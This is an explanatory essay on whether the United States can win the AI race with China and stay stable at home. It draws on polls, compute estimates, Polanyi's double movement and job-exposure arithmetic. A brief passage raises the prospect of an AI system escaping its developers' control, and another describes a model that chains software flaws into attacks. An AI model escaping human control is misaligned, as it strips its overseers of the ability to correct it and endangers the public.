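# Can a Country Win the AI Race and Stay Stable at Home? The Argument and the Historical Evidence

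## What is the AI race, and what would count as winning it?

The AI race is the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and put it to use first. Companies do most of the competing, while governments supply money, land, electricity, export rules and much of the rhetoric. Since 2025 the American government has treated winning as a national aim. People disagree about whether a country can pursue that aim and stay stable at home. Some hold that the technological lead, meaning possession of the most capable AI systems or the most computing power to build them, determines everything else. Others expect that pursuing the lead without regard to jobs, safety, costs and consent will provoke a backlash (organised opposition in opinion, votes, law or protest) and so weaken the country that holds it. Testing either view requires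 knowing who is ahead in what, and what each side means by winning.

### Why governments care

Officials in both countries regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads into nearly every industry and the armed forces. Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, explained the American reasoning in a recorded conversation, Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Many in Washington believe that the country with the long-run advantage in AI will be the safest, richest and best able to defend its way of life. Kahl also worries that if Chinese systems became the world's standard, people far outside China would get their information through models that reflected the Communist Party's values.

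The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025), a summary from the American research institute RAND. Its purposes differ somewhat from American ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want a tool that speeds up many sectors at once. She said they are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people in the field take to mean AI that matches the ablest humans across a wide range of mental work. Chinese policymakers also fear AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use it against China's political and ideological security, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

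RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most people in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. People can want that lead and still object to its local effects, so the survey is weak evidence that they consent to any particular way of achieving it.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

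A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as competing for that level largely among themselves. China has dozens of competitive developers, including giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance and a food-delivery company, Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul sees having so many developers as an advantage, since one or two can fail without taking China out of contention.

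Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, while users of a closed model go through the developer's own interface. The USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, draws this distinction in *Two Loops* (2026).

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone may download, gives a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, had 337, a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days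 earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and trailed by 177 days. The United States therefore leads overall but is about three months behind China in open-weight models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give different results. Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), a *New York Times* report. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when Moonshot launched the model in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on a widely used index. Rankings also change quickly. The previous Kimi model fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September.

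The American advantage is much larger in computing power, or compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

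Spending follows the same pattern. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the version of Chan's testimony published by Brookings. There is disagreement about how Chinese firms stay within months of American ones with so much less compute. Kahl credits talent, data and motivation. The US government accuses the Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation, meaning training their models to imitate the capabilities of American ones.

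The picture changes again with diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms, public services and the armed forces. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%, because large firms adopt sooner. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reviews a survey with a higher figure for individuals, about 41% of whom said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

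China's strength is in factories. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND point out that China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has begun to run some plants around the clock without workers. RAND researchers found a similar pattern among 1,181 AI developers, in a report reprinted in Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026). American developers cluster in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, while Chinese developers are more common in robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing and energy. However, what developers build is only indirect evidence of what factories use, and China trails in AI revenue. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

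### Three definitions of winning

The White House set out the American government's aim in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which President Trump opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, signed by three officials, argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won. The plan proposes lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supply, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips from rivals.

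The plan promises AI that complements people's work rather than replacing it, proposes retraining and a federal hub to study AI's effects on jobs, and identifies slow adoption in large organisations, more than any shortage of models, as today's bottleneck. But it treats these benefits as consequences of victory or means to it. Under this definition, the United States would still win the race if it achieved dominance while its workers lost ground, though it would have broken a promise.

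Even dominance can mean different things. David Sacks, one of the signatories and Trump's AI adviser at the time, has proposed a market-share test, quoted by Kahl and Mitre, under which the United States wins if 80 percent of the world uses American technology, from chips to models, and loses if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. A country could have the best model and still fail that test, because many users will settle for a cheaper one they can download. The White House planners recognised this danger and asked for leading American open-weight models. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance at all.

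Kahl and Mitre replace the single race with five:

- **Innovation**, the race towards AGI. American companies hold a narrow and fragile lead.
- **National security**, or getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Slow procurement hampers the Pentagon, while the Chinese state can turn commercial technology to military use more directly.
- **The economy**, where the task is to spread AI through every industry while managing the disruption.
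- **The global technology stack**: the chips, data centres, models and standards on which other countries come to depend. Chinese firms offer subsidised, "good enough" systems in poorer countries that American investors neglect.
- **The race to the bottom**, in which rivals cut corners on safety in order to go faster. Both countries should stay out of this one.

The definition of winning therefore includes stability at home, as part of the economic race. Kahl and Mitre think the prospect of mass unemployment could cause major instability in the United States, and they recommend retraining, new labour laws and stronger unemployment benefits. They do not explain how to combine the results of the different races, so readers could disagree about whether a country that won on innovation but lost on the economy had won overall.

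Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, goes further. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) writes that if the United States pulls ahead of China on some relative measure but does not make its people more secure or give them greater opportunity, "then it will have failed—full stop". He also rejects the idea of a finish line, because the competition has no end date. He wants the United States to hold four enduring advantages instead: an industrial base that can both invent and produce, a military that adapts fast enough to deter war, a digital order built on democratic values, and a floor of stability in relations with China. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Sullivan argues that inventions raise productivity only when people use them widely, and he thinks the Soviet Union lost the Cold War's technological contest because it failed to spread its inventions in this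 way.

Sullivan still considers a lead necessary, though not sufficient. He defends the chip export controls he helped design and believes relaxing them would surrender a decisive advantage. But his test has no clear measure of success. It doesn't specify which Americans should gain security and opportunity, or by what year, so a government that is ahead can always say the benefits are on their way.

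The same outcome can be a win under one definition and a loss under another. Suppose that by the end of 2027 the American lead in models has grown to a full year and most of the world runs its AI on American chips. Suppose also that American firms have used the new models mainly to cut clerical staff, that retraining has reached few of those who lost their jobs, and that electricity costs more in towns near the new data centres. By the Action Plan's standard, the United States has clearly won. Kahl and Mitre would count wins in innovation and the global stack and a loss in the economic race. By Sullivan's test, the country has failed unless Americans gained enough in safety or in other work to outweigh these harms.

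If instead Chinese models drew level with American ones while Americans grew safer and better off, the United States would have lost the race as the White House defines it, but Sullivan would have little to complain about. A defender of the Action Plan would answer that this could not last, because a country that gave up the lead would soon begin to lose its security and prosperity too. The choice of definition depends heavily on whether that causal claim is true.

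### Four levels of instability

The hypothetical case leaves open how the losers would respond. People who expect them to resist usually argue from the recent history of trade. American companies moved factory work to countries with cheaper labour (offshoring), and from the 1990s to about 2010 imports from China rose so fast that economists call the rise the China shock. Researchers trace the consequences using exposure, a measure of how hard a shock is likely to hit a place, given its industries, or a worker, given the tasks of the job. A town that makes furniture, for example, is more exposed to furniture imports than a town whose economy depends on a university. The suspicion is that exposed places turned to populism, a politics of the left or the right that sets a wronged people against a corrupt or self-serving elite.

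A country is stable at home when it settles its disputes through institutions that people accept, without widespread disorder or abrupt reversals of policy. It can lose this stability to very different degrees, and four levels are worth distinguishing.

1. **Public disapproval.** People tell pollsters and politicians that they dislike the technology, or the companies and officials behind it. Construction and sales may carry on as before.
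2. **Electoral defeat of those in power.** Voters remove a government or its allies, at least partly because of the technology and its effects. The "partly because" is hard to establish, since voters seldom decide on one issue.
3. **Laws that halt or reverse a policy.** A legislature or local council stops what firms or the government were doing, for example through a moratorium, a legal halt for a set time or until builders meet certain conditions, on new data centres.
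4. **Disorder, violence or the breakdown of a regime.** Disputes leave the institutions altogether, through riots, sabotage or killings, or through the fall of the constitutional order itself.

Disapproval and electoral defeat are normal in a democracy and arguably show its institutions at work. They threaten stability when they lead to abrupt reversals or disorder. Legal halts are a more immediate danger to the technological lead, because a country that cannot build data centres cannot add compute at home. A country also need not pass through these levels in order. A county council can block a project while the national government stays popular, and China, a one-party state, holds no competitive national elections that could remove its leaders. Evidence for one level is therefore poor evidence for another. For example, a hostile poll does not reliably predict a riot, and a law can stop construction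 even where there has been no unrest.

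## Why do some hold that the technological lead decides everything?

If a country that loses the lead soon loses its security and prosperity, disputes over jobs and electricity bills can wait, because only the winner will be able to settle them well. President Trump expressed this view in September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, adds that he expected winning to help with the technology's risks too. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

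Officials do not act as though the technological lead literally decides everything. In November Bessent described a new dialogue in which Washington and Beijing will exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the arrangement contains no commitment to slow down. The belief behind the slogans is that safety and welfare depend on the lead. It rests on claims about how a lead grows, what a country gains from it abroad and how losing it affects the country at home.

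### A lead that grows by itself

The boldest claim is that a small lead can become permanent, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine. The number of human researchers and the speed at which they work now limit progress. On this view, that limit disappears once AI systems can do most or all of the research, and each system helps build a better successor. The leading laboratory always has the best system for this work, so its lead widens with every round. The winner would end up with a "decisive strategic advantage", a position strong enough to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically.

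A milder version of the argument starts from compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, which in turn let it get more out of each chip. This feedback speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they enforced export controls and stopped Chinese firms from imitating American models. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

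Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because some experiments must wait for the results of others, this might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models. The American laboratory would then achieve in a year what took the Chinese one almost 23 months, so a six-month lead would grow to nearly 17 months in that year if neither side learned anything from the other.

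Nothing like this has happened so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States has not gained a durable lead in capability, despite its advantage in compute and its $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. One reason is that each level of capability soon becomes cheap. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

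Rivals also copy the leader. They read published research, train their models on the outputs of better ones, and may steal the models themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that laboratories' current cybersecurity cannot prevent theft by states. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight. If so, faster progress by the leader also speeds up its rivals.

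Defenders of the lead reply that copying is a failure of enforcement, which governments can correct. Anthropic blames the narrow gap on distillation and evasion of export controls. Its examples include a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, and Chinese firms' remote use of American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close off this remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. In September, Bessent repeated the government's complaint about distillation to Congress and urged it to support more American open-source AI, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). Anthropic also credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent, and its forecast remains untested because nobody has yet seen how wide the gap would be without copying.

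The other half of the forecast, that AI will speed up the building of AI, looks much stronger than it did a year ago. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants to slow this process without giving up the American lead. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter stating, according to a summary by the American think tank IFP, that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) was more reserved in March, describing the evidence for a self-reinforcing loop as limited but suggestive. It reported that AI already wrote code much faster than people and could sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas would work.

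The loop may not favour the leader, because Chinese laboratories also use AI in their research, and their AI is only some months behind. If the loop speeds up everyone equally, the gap in months will stay the same, but each month will contain more progress. A six-month lead would then be worth as much as a year's lead was when progress was half as fast. The lead would be more valuable, but it would not become permanent.

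### What a lead buys abroad

The military argument is most concrete in cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it against American infrastructure. A lead of a few months matters because an attacker can exploit a flaw until the defender repairs it.

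Anthropic expects a similar advantage in autonomous targeting and in coordinating swarms of drones, where it thinks a government could field a new capability within weeks. It also expects leading models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would extend to other technologies with military uses.

Superiority in some tasks is still far from dominance. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that the leader might need a swift and very substantial advantage to undermine another country's nuclear deterrent. It also discusses the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which would favour the country with more factories. A government that feared subjugation might also sabotage or bomb its rival's laboratories before the lead became decisive, so pursuing total security could provoke an attack.

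Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that a lead in AI could be decisive unless it took effect at once. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build a superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Roggeveen replies that being first mattered enormously during the Second World War, while coming second, third or fourth may have made much less difference in the Cold War. On this reasoning, the value of a lead in AI depends partly on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

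Wang also objects, as Sullivan does, that the race has no finish line. Many defenders of the lead agree. Anthropic, for example, describes a continuing contest in which each year's advantage brings benefits that year. But this weakens another part of the case, because a government that asks its citizens to put up with lost jobs or higher bills until the race is won can't tell them when that will be if the race has no end.

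A lead may also bring income and influence. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that abundant compute lets the United States spread AI widely at home, support several leading companies and reinvest efficiency gains in the industry. It also lets American firms sell AI services abroad, which is harder for Chinese firms because China is short of compute. Parrack estimates that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China could.

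Anthropic describes how these gains could reinforce one another. Other countries would prefer to ally with the leader, which would enlarge the market for American AI and the group of countries that set its rules. Money and talent would follow, extending the lead. In the testimony published by Brookings, Chan grants that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the pursuit of AGI mattered, but she says Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI.

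Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, takes this doubt further in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asks why manufacturing, energy, education, minerals and alliances should be treated as secondary, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination. Anthropic partly accepts the point. It calls model intelligence the most important front of the competition, but concedes that China could overcome a deficit there by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. It also lists resilience, a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic transition, as a separate front. It calls resilience a critical advantage but does not discuss it further, so one of the most detailed arguments for the lead offers little guidance on how a country can stay stable at home.

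### The means to protect people

Those who put the lead first extend their case to domestic politics by arguing that a country that falls behind cannot look after its own citizens. They say it would have less income to tax, less say over the rules, and a weaker position in negotiations. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" in September 2026 but warned that losing the edge to China would threaten national security.

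Anthropic adds that when rivals are close, cutting corners on safety becomes more tempting, which is the race to the bottom that Kahl and Mitre describe, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The analyst Chris McGuire also argues that a lead gives a government room to regulate. If they are right, people who care most about safety or workers have a reason to want a large lead.

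The Chinese Communist Party's *Global Times* published a reply, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). It quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who believes that Washington's preoccupation with containing China pushes safety aside, and observes that declaring a winner would not remove the shared risks. The Chinese government has an interest in weaker American restrictions, but the observation holds whoever makes it, since an AI system that escapes its developers' control is dangerous in either country. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

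### Vance's answer to the populists

Vice President JD Vance has tried harder than most officials to show that workers gain from the pursuit of the technological lead. He made the case on 18 March 2025 at a conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* describes the speech as an attempt to mend a split in Trump's coalition between technologists such as Elon Musk and populists such as Steve Bannon. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) said he belonged to "both tribes" and denied that they had to clash.

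Vance begins the speech with the purpose of work, quoting Pope John Paul II and concluding that in a healthy economy technology makes labour more valuable instead of replacing it. His example is the cash machine, which many people in the 1970s expected to replace bank tellers. More people now work in customer service in finance than when the machine was introduced, and Vance says that they do more interesting work for better pay. He concedes that innovation sometimes disrupts the labour market, but says the American habit has been to make people more productive and then raise their wages.

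Vance then concedes much to the populists. He says that when factories moved abroad, workers lost their financial security and their sense of identity, as individuals and as communities. He recalls a Silicon Valley dinner around 2016 where he worried aloud that the country could become rich enough to support people without jobs and still destroy something dignified in work. A chief executive at the table was unworried and suggested that fully immersive digital gaming would replace the lost sense of purpose.

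Vance blames the losses on globalisation, and specifically on two mistakes he attributes to the leaders of the past 40 years. One was the belief that rich countries could keep product design while poorer ones did the manufacturing. But designers and manufacturers share ideas and even staff, so the places that made things became good at designing them. He cites shipbuilding as a warning. The United States built three Liberty ships every two days during the Second World War and now builds about five commercial ships a year, while China builds more than the rest of the world combined.

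Vance also says the leaders let firms become dependent on cheap labour. A company that can cut costs by moving to a poorer country or hiring low-paid immigrants has less reason to invent anything. He concludes that workers and innovators "have the same enemy" and that "in the long run, it's technology that increases the value of labor." His remedies are tariffs, strict immigration enforcement, cheaper energy, lighter regulation and tax breaks for investment in factories and research.

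This is a coherent case for making technology at home, but it gives less support to the idea that a lead in AI decides everything. If design follows manufacturing, a country with the best models but few factories should expect to lose its advantage in models too. Vance himself calls for an industrial revival alongside the lead in AI.

His contrast between innovation and cheap labour is also harder to apply to AI than to the steam engine. A firm that uses an AI agent to do a clerk's work for less than a clerk's wage is innovating, but the clerk may see the agent as much like an offshore competitor. The contrast holds where AI makes workers more productive, but not where it does the job alone. Cash machines show that whether automation preserves jobs can depend on circumstances. The economist James Bessen found in *Learning by Doing* (2015) that the machines made bank branches cheaper to run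 by reducing the number of tellers each needed, and that banks opened enough new branches to keep total teller employment up. American banks have since cut teller jobs as customers switched to mobile banking.

The speech's argument therefore depends on the phrase "in the long run". The measures Vance lists shield workers from foreign competition and lower firms' costs, on the assumption that firms will pass on the gains as wages. None of them compensates or retrains workers displaced by American software.

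### Does falling behind cause the unrest?

Vance's account of the lost factories supports the larger claim that countries become unstable when they lose a technological contest. On this reading, the old industrial towns suffered because competitors overtook them, so a country can protect other towns by staying ahead.

David Autor and Gordon Hanson, two of the economists who measured the damage of the China shock, offer the most alarming version of this argument. Their 2025 essay in the *New York Times*, *We Warned About the First China Shock. The Next One Will Be Worse*, recalls that the first shock helped erase nearly a quarter of American manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2007. They argue that China is now contesting industries the United States had long led, including aviation, AI, microprocessors, robotics and biotechnology. They cite a count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute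 in which the United States led China in 60 of 64 important technologies in 2003–2007, and China led in 57 in 2019–2023. The institute counts influential research papers, so its figures measure scientific strength more directly than sales or jobs. Still, losing these industries would do more harm than losing furniture or toys, because they bring high profits, further inventions and leverage over other countries.

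The first shock counts against the claim that a national lead protects people. It came while the United States led in software, the internet and chip design, but those successes did little for furniture-making towns because the new jobs were in other places and required other skills. Autor and Hanson therefore want the government to help workers through the next wave of job losses as well as compete harder in advanced industries.

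Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard, links income to politics in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with others. When most families live better than they used to, they worry less about their rank and are readier to tolerate newcomers and minorities and to support democratic institutions. When living standards stagnate, comparison with others matters more, and people grow defensive. Friedman finds this pattern in the histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He acknowledges that the American Depression of the 1930s is a large exception, because it led to broader social protection instead of a retreat from democracy.

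If AI becomes the main source of growth, Friedman's thesis gives a country good reason to want AI. But Friedman is concerned with whether most people's living standards rise, so his thesis supports pursuing the lead only as far as the lead raises ordinary incomes. A country in second place could have fast, widely shared growth, while the leader could grow quickly with nearly all the gains going to a few people.

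### Does a foreign rival unite a country?

Defenders of this view also expect stability at home because people may accept sacrifices and set aside their quarrels when a foreign rival threatens them. Americans responded to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 with large new programmes in space and education.

Rachel Myrick, a political scientist, tested the general idea in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021). A threat might reduce division by giving politicians of both parties the same information about an adversary, or by reminding citizens that they share a nation. Myrick tested the first explanation by using computational text analysis of congressional speeches to see whether security threats narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to foreign adversaries. She tested the second by using opinion polls to see whether threats reduced people's hostility to the other party.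 She then ran a survey experiment that heightened some respondents' sense of the security threat from China.

Myrick found little support for the idea that external threats reduce polarisation among politicians or the public. People's responses depended on the political climate at the time of the threat. In a divided country, the parties are likely to argue about the rival as well. Her study concerns security threats, and a contest over technology may work differently. A survey experiment also cannot reproduce a shock on the scale of Sputnik. But the findings give no reason to assume that competition with China will by itself settle disputes over AI.

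Polls also show that Americans value the lead in AI when asked about it alone. In RAND's survey, 72% rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance, and 37% gave it the full 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% called it extremely or very important in June 2026. Many think China is already ahead. Pew found that 41% of women and 31% of men thought China was more advanced in AI, while 7% of women and 18% of men thought the United States was.

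People rank the technological lead lower when they see it beside other aims. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC poll in the autumn of 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

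Questions that force a choice between speed and rules mostly favour rules:

- In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological competitiveness, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. 80% said yes, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The question did not mention China.
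- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 survey that did make China part of the choice. A majority of voters still preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead.
- A Politico poll in September 2026 set the risk of disaster against the risk of falling behind. Although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

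People's answers to polls about AI policy can change when pollsters mention China. In an older survey, America's New Majority Project asked the same people for their views before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits.

It also moves some groups more than others. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters were especially likely to put the lead first. A politician who invokes China can therefore rally one side without persuading the other, much as Myrick's findings would predict. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a Chinese breakthrough that visibly harmed Americans could change them. As of autumn 2026, most Republicans and Democrats agree that the government should protect workers.

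## How could a lead in technology weaken the country that holds it?

Defenders of the lead say that a country needs it in order to look after its people. Their critics accept that a technological lead can bring wealth and military power, but think a country will lose both if it pursues the lead in a way its own people refuse to tolerate. Their argument has five steps:

1. Firms and governments deploy AI quickly, and some people lose work, pay or status as a result.
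2. The losses fall heavily on particular places or groups, while the gains go to a few owners or reach everyone else in amounts too small to notice.
3. The people who lose organise, or politicians organise them.
4. Governments respond with bans, abrupt reversals or paralysis.
5. The country then competes worse than it would have done otherwise.

Each step is plausible, but the argument depends on all of them. If each had a 70% chance of following the one before it, the whole sequence would have only about a 17% chance of happening.

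### Polanyi's double movement

The idea comes largely from Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) blamed the collapse of the nineteenth-century liberal order on the attempt to let markets regulate themselves. People had traded goods for millennia, but Polanyi thought rules enforced by governments or communities had usually kept markets within limits, an arrangement he called embedding. In early nineteenth-century Britain, reformers removed those limits and let supply and demand set the price of labour and land as well as goods. Polanyi called labour and land fictitious commodities, because nobody produces people or nature in order to sell them. Workers whose wages collapse still have to eat, so they can't wait for the price to recover as a cotton merchant can.

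A "countermovement" followed, in which parliaments passed factory laws to protect workers and tariffs to protect farming, and central banks managed the money supply because falling prices could ruin sound businesses. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the effort to restrain them the double movement. Nobody coordinated the restraint. Mayhew's *Markets to Market to Protection* explains that landowners, bankers and merchants joined workers in seeking protection.

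According to Dale's *Karl Polanyi's The Great Transformation*, Polanyi thought that protection from markets saved society but also damaged the economy on which society depended. Dale calls the common reading, in which markets go too far and society pulls them back, misleading. Unemployment was Polanyi's clearest example. A government could reduce it by expanding credit, but this tended to raise prices and cut exports, which put pressure on a currency tied to gold. Each partial remedy created new strains and new demands for protection. Workers had won the vote and gained influence over the state, while business owners still controlled industry. Each side used its power against the other, and Polanyi believed that fascism grew out of the deadlock.

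Polanyi's theory is better at explaining why reactions happen than at predicting when. Mayhew says he was plainly wrong to claim that the United States had no double movement until after 1890. Polanyi also expected the self-regulating market to disappear for good, but *Karl Polanyi and Institutional Change* points out that by the end of the twentieth century governments around the world had again embraced stable currencies and the free movement of capital. Supporters of the theory can always say that the countermovement has yet to arrive, so the theory is testable only with more specific claims about who will react and how.

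### Who loses and who gains

Jeremy Shapiro, research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, applies Polanyi's ideas to AI in *The Next Great Transformation*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argues that AI turns thinking and judgement into commodities, as the industrial market did with physical labour. His main example is junior work in law, accounting and consulting. Firms increasingly use AI to review documents and draft contracts, tasks beginners used to learn the trade by doing. Total employment might not fall, even as study and effort become a less reliable way to advance.

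Shapiro also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, and that roughly half of those could be harmed. This is only a forecast, and for the argument to hold, pay or employment would have to fall in exposed jobs after firms adopted AI, compared with similar jobs elsewhere. If displaced workers soon found equally good work, or AI raised pay in exposed jobs, the argument would fail at its first step.

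Researchers will find it hard to measure AI's effect on jobs. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that firms already blame AI for layoffs that had other causes. The best evidence on whether AI is assisting workers or taking over whole jobs is the AI companies' own usage data, and governments have seen little of it.

Even real losses may have little political effect if they are scattered. Shapiro expects the gains from AI to go to the firms and regions that control data and computing power, while the costs of adjustment spread widely. The China shock, by contrast, hit particular towns very hard.

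Suppose a country has 50 million equally paid workers, all of whom vote, spread evenly across 100 electoral districts. AI brings a gross gain worth 2% of the country's wage bill, but one million workers lose 30% of their pay, or 0.6% of the wage bill. The country's net gain is therefore 1.4% of the wage bill. If everyone earned $50,000 a year before AI, each of those one million workers loses $15,000 a year. The gross gain, shared equally among the other 49 million, would be worth about $1,020 a year each. If it went to shareholders instead, most workers would get nothing.

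Suppose the million workers who lost pay all live in 20 of the districts. In each of those districts, 50,000 of the 500,000 workers, or 10%, have lost pay. If half of them switch from the governing party to the opposition, the governing party loses five points and the opposition gains five, so the margin moves by 10 points. If the million workers are instead spread evenly across the country, they make up 2% of the workers in every district, and the same rate of switching moves the margin by only 2 points.

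Concentrated losses don't necessarily make the governing party lose more seats than widespread losses would. If it holds all 100 districts, by margins spread evenly between 0 and 40 points, it would lose about five seats from a 10-point shift in 20 typical districts, and about five from a 2-point shift in all 100. The result of the concentrated shift depends on which districts suffer. The party would lose all 20 if it held each by less than 10 points, and none if it held each by more.

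Pay losses concentrated in one area may matter more in local politics than in national elections. People can see each loss as private bad luck if only one worker in fifty is affected, but if one in ten has lost pay, most people know somebody affected. A local candidate can then campaign on the issue, and the council may be able to refuse planning permission for the next data centre.

People can also share a loss without living near one another. Leicht thinks unemployment among recent graduates would be especially explosive, because many families hope that study and hard work will lead their children to a good career. He contrasts this with the limited sympathy the rest of the country felt for displaced steelworkers in their fifties. The older workers could also retire early with some financial help, which a 22-year-old cannot do.

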